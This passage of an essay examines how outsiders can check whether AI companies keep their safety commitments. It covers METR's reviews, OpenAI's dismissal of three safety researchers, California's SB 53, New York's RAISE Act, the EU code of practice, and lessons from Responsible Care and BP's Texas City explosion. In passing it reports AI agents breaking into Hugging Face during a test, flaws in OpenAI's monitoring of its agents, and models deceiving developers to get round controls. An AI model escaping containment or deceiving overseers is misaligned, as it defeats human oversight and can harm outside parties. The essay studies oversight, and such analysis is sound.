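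METR's independence also deserves some scrutiny. It took no payment, but it used free access to Anthropic's models, and it acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. One team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic. METR disclosed this and had a colleague with no such conflict review the person's work. These are sensible precautions, but only a few organisations can do this sort of review, and their staff are the people AI companies want to hire.

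### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

METR has worked inside OpenAI too. Its staff investigated the agents that attacked Hugging Face, and Bot Mutiny reports that METR and Redwood Research also spent three weeks examining the system OpenAI used to monitor its internal agents and found vulnerabilities in it. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected its live systems, but METR has not verified this.

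Reviewers depend on employees who can tell them where to look. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, in a dispute over this kind of contact. Korbak and Balesni had led the 2025 paper that urged developers to keep models' reasoning monitorable. The Wall Street Journal first reported the dismissals on 1 October, and said the company accused the three of sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation.

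The researchers replied on 8 October in an open letter to OpenAI's safety committees and its Mission Advisory Council. They denied mishandling sensitive information and wrote that communications about their dismissal had made former colleagues "afraid to speak", according to Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026). Korbak said OpenAI had told him he was fired for how he communicated with METR, but he said talking to METR was his job. According to the letter, Balesni, who worked with other companies on keeping AI reasoning monitorable, had been careful to remove sensitive details before sharing anything. Balesni believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

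OpenAI responded the next day. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) quotes its statement that an investigation had found the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". OpenAI also said that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that its work required a high degree of trust. It did not say which information or policies it meant.

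The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Someone whose job is to talk to METR can still share something he was not allowed to, and he can do so in good faith if the limits are unclear. A company also has good reason to set such limits, because outside reviewers can lose information, as METR nearly did in May. Without seeing the messages and the policies, an outsider cannot reliably tell whether OpenAI enforced a reasonable rule or punished people for being too open.

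The effect on future reviews depends less on who was right than on whether employees know what they may tell a reviewer. If they do not know, their safest course is to say very little. OpenAI could reduce this problem, without discussing the three researchers, by publishing what its staff may share with reviewers and who decides in doubtful cases. Anthropic's agreement for METR's investigation of the security-test incidents goes some way towards this by letting employees share confidential information.

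### Laws on frameworks and incident reports

Until recently, a company that ignored its own safety policy risked little beyond damage to its reputation. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, added legal penalties. Its main duties apply to developers that train very large models and have annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and not make materially false or misleading statements about whether they are following it. The state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation.

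SB 53 makes a deliberate breach or a missed step much riskier for a company, but it does little to stop the company from amending its commitments. A company may change its framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days of a material change. Anthropic could therefore have dropped its pledge to pause in much the way it did, even under this law.

The law is also ambiguous wherever the company's own wording is. In the February 2026 dispute over safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex, the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53. OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied, because its tests had not shown that the model could work alone for long periods. The plain text of the Preparedness Framework supports the Midas Project's reading, but OpenAI wrote it and can say what it intended. Such a law also gives a company's lawyers a reason to prefer vague promises.

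SB 53 requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The narrow definition covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has occurred, and theft of model weights or loss of control over a model if either causes death or injury. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

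Most of the errors of 2025 and 2026 would not meet the law's definition. Grading a model's reasoning by mistake injures nobody, nor does leaving biological filters off if nobody exploits their absence. Even the Hugging Face break-in would qualify only under the clause about deception, and lawyers could dispute whether ExploitGym was a test designed to provoke such behaviour. The law therefore leaves most near misses to the company's discretion, although they are among the most useful events to learn from.

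New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is similar in most respects but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident after determining that one has occurred. It also creates an office to oversee large developers and sets penalties of up to $3 million for repeated violations. It is due to take effect in January 2027.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but developers can follow it to show that they meet binding duties under the EU's AI Act. OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed it. Signatories with the most capable models must write a safety framework, carry it out and give it to the EU's AI Office, so the regulator can read more than the public can. They must also report serious incidents within two to 15 days, depending on the harm. The limit is five days for serious cybersecurity breaches involving a model,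 even if nobody is hurt. The Hugging Face break-in fits that description much better than California's, although it is less clear how the rules apply to a research model that OpenAI never put on the market.

These laws have two further limits as a way of comparing promises with practice. Companies make many of the reports in confidence, so a regulator may know about an error that the public does not. The laws also apply only to developers, so METR and the AI Security Institute had no duty under them to report a stolen key or a test that reached real people. Both published their accounts by choice.

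### What happened when the chemical industry regulated itself

In 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The American chemical industry's trade association responded a few years later with a programme called Responsible Care. Member companies promised to follow codes on matters such as preventing pollution, handling chemicals safely and informing the public. At first nobody from outside checked whether they did, and a member that fell short faced no serious penalty.

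Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested whether the programme worked in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They used the US government's register of toxic releases to measure how much each company's plants polluted, adjusting for the toxicity of the chemicals and each plant's size and type of business. They compared members with non-member chemical companies from the late 1980s to the mid-1990s.

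The whole industry became cleaner over that time, so a member could truthfully report progress. But King and Lenox found no evidence that members had improved faster than non-members, and some evidence that they had improved more slowly. Companies that polluted more for their size had also been more likely to join. King and Lenox explained these results by arguing that a programme without penalties attracts companies that want a reputation for being careful but do not intend to do the work.

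This does not prove that membership made any company worse, because companies chose whether to join, and those that did may have differed from the others in ways the data did not capture. Routine pollution also differs from the risk of another Bhopal. The association later made outside certification compulsory, which suggests it came to see the lack of checks as a weakness.

The White House commitments had the same weakness, since nobody was responsible for monitoring whether the companies kept them. The scoring studies also lack two things King and Lenox had when they studied Responsible Care: a group of companies that had made no promise, and an outcome that every large plant was legally required to report in the same way each year. Wang and colleagues scored only companies that had signed, using documents those companies had chosen to publish. To repeat King and Lenox's test for AI, researchers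 would need a common register of incidents and near misses that also covered developers without a safety policy. They would also have to allow for how hard each company looked for errors, since a company that reports more may simply be better at finding them.

### Injury rates at Texas City

Accurate figures can mislead if they measure the wrong thing. On 23 March 2005, workers restarting a unit at BP's Texas City refinery overfilled a tower with flammable liquid. The liquid escaped and formed a vapour cloud that exploded, killing 15 people and injuring about 180.

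BP set up an independent panel under James Baker, a former US secretary of state, to examine safety at its five American refineries. The panel reported in January 2007 that BP had treated its falling rate of personal injuries as a sign that its refineries were safe. Injury rates mostly reflect falls, cuts and similar accidents, and are very little help in judging process safety, which means keeping dangerous materials inside the pipes and tanks. Handrails and training can prevent falls, but preventing explosions depends on maintaining instruments, testing alarms and repairing equipment on time. BP had worked hard to reduce personal injuries, and its success gave managers false confidence about process safety.

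Counting explosions would not have helped much either, because they are rare. A refinery with a 2% chance of a major explosion each year has about an 82% chance (0.98¹⁰) of going ten years without one, so a dangerous plant will usually have a perfect record. The Baker panel recommended that BP also track signs of trouble that appear before an accident. Overdue inspections of safety equipment are a typical example.

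AI companies publish plenty of figures that resemble injury rates. How often a model refuses a harmful request or flatters a user is worth knowing, and is easy to measure because it happens often. But GPT-5.6 Sol's score on such a test would have revealed nothing about whether OpenAI's test network could hold it. The equivalents of an overdue inspection would be figures such as these:

- the share of evaluations in which someone confirmed that the network was isolated before the test began
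- the share of training episodes in which a grader could read the model's reasoning
- the time between a serious alert and the decision to stop or continue a run
- the number of known faults still unrepaired after their deadline

Anthropic already publishes estimates of the second figure, and its target of keeping it below 0.1% is specific enough for a reviewer to check. Publishing the others would reveal few secrets. Refinery engineers know from long experience which faults come before an explosion, while AI developers are still learning which faults come before a serious error. Reviewers could use figures like these to detect another open connection more reliably than an outdated decision like AISI's to allow internet access.

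The methods detect different failures, and each depends on somebody being willing to disclose or record something:

| Method | What it can detect | What it cannot detect |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring companies' own documents | Promises with no published evidence behind them, and differences in openness between companies | Whether a company did what it described, or did something it never described |
| Expert grades, such as the AI Safety Index | Weak plans, and questionable conduct that has become public | Errors nobody has disclosed, or whether the best company is good enough |
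| Outside review of a risk document | Weak arguments, miscounted evidence and public wording that is more reassuring than the private version | Problems in material the company withholds or does not know about |
| Outside investigators with access to staff, logs and systems | Faults in the systems themselves, and warnings that staff explained away | Anything outside the agreed scope, or known only to employees who are afraid to talk |
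| Laws on frameworks and incident reports | Breaches of clearly worded rules, and incidents that meet the legal definition | Most near misses, breaches of vague rules, and promises that a company has lawfully withdrawn |
| Comparing outcomes with those of companies that made no promise | Whether a commitment changed what companies did | Rare disasters, or anything at all until companies record incidents in the same way |
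| Tracking faults that come before an accident | Missed checks and slow responses, before they do harm | Dangers nobody has thought to measure |
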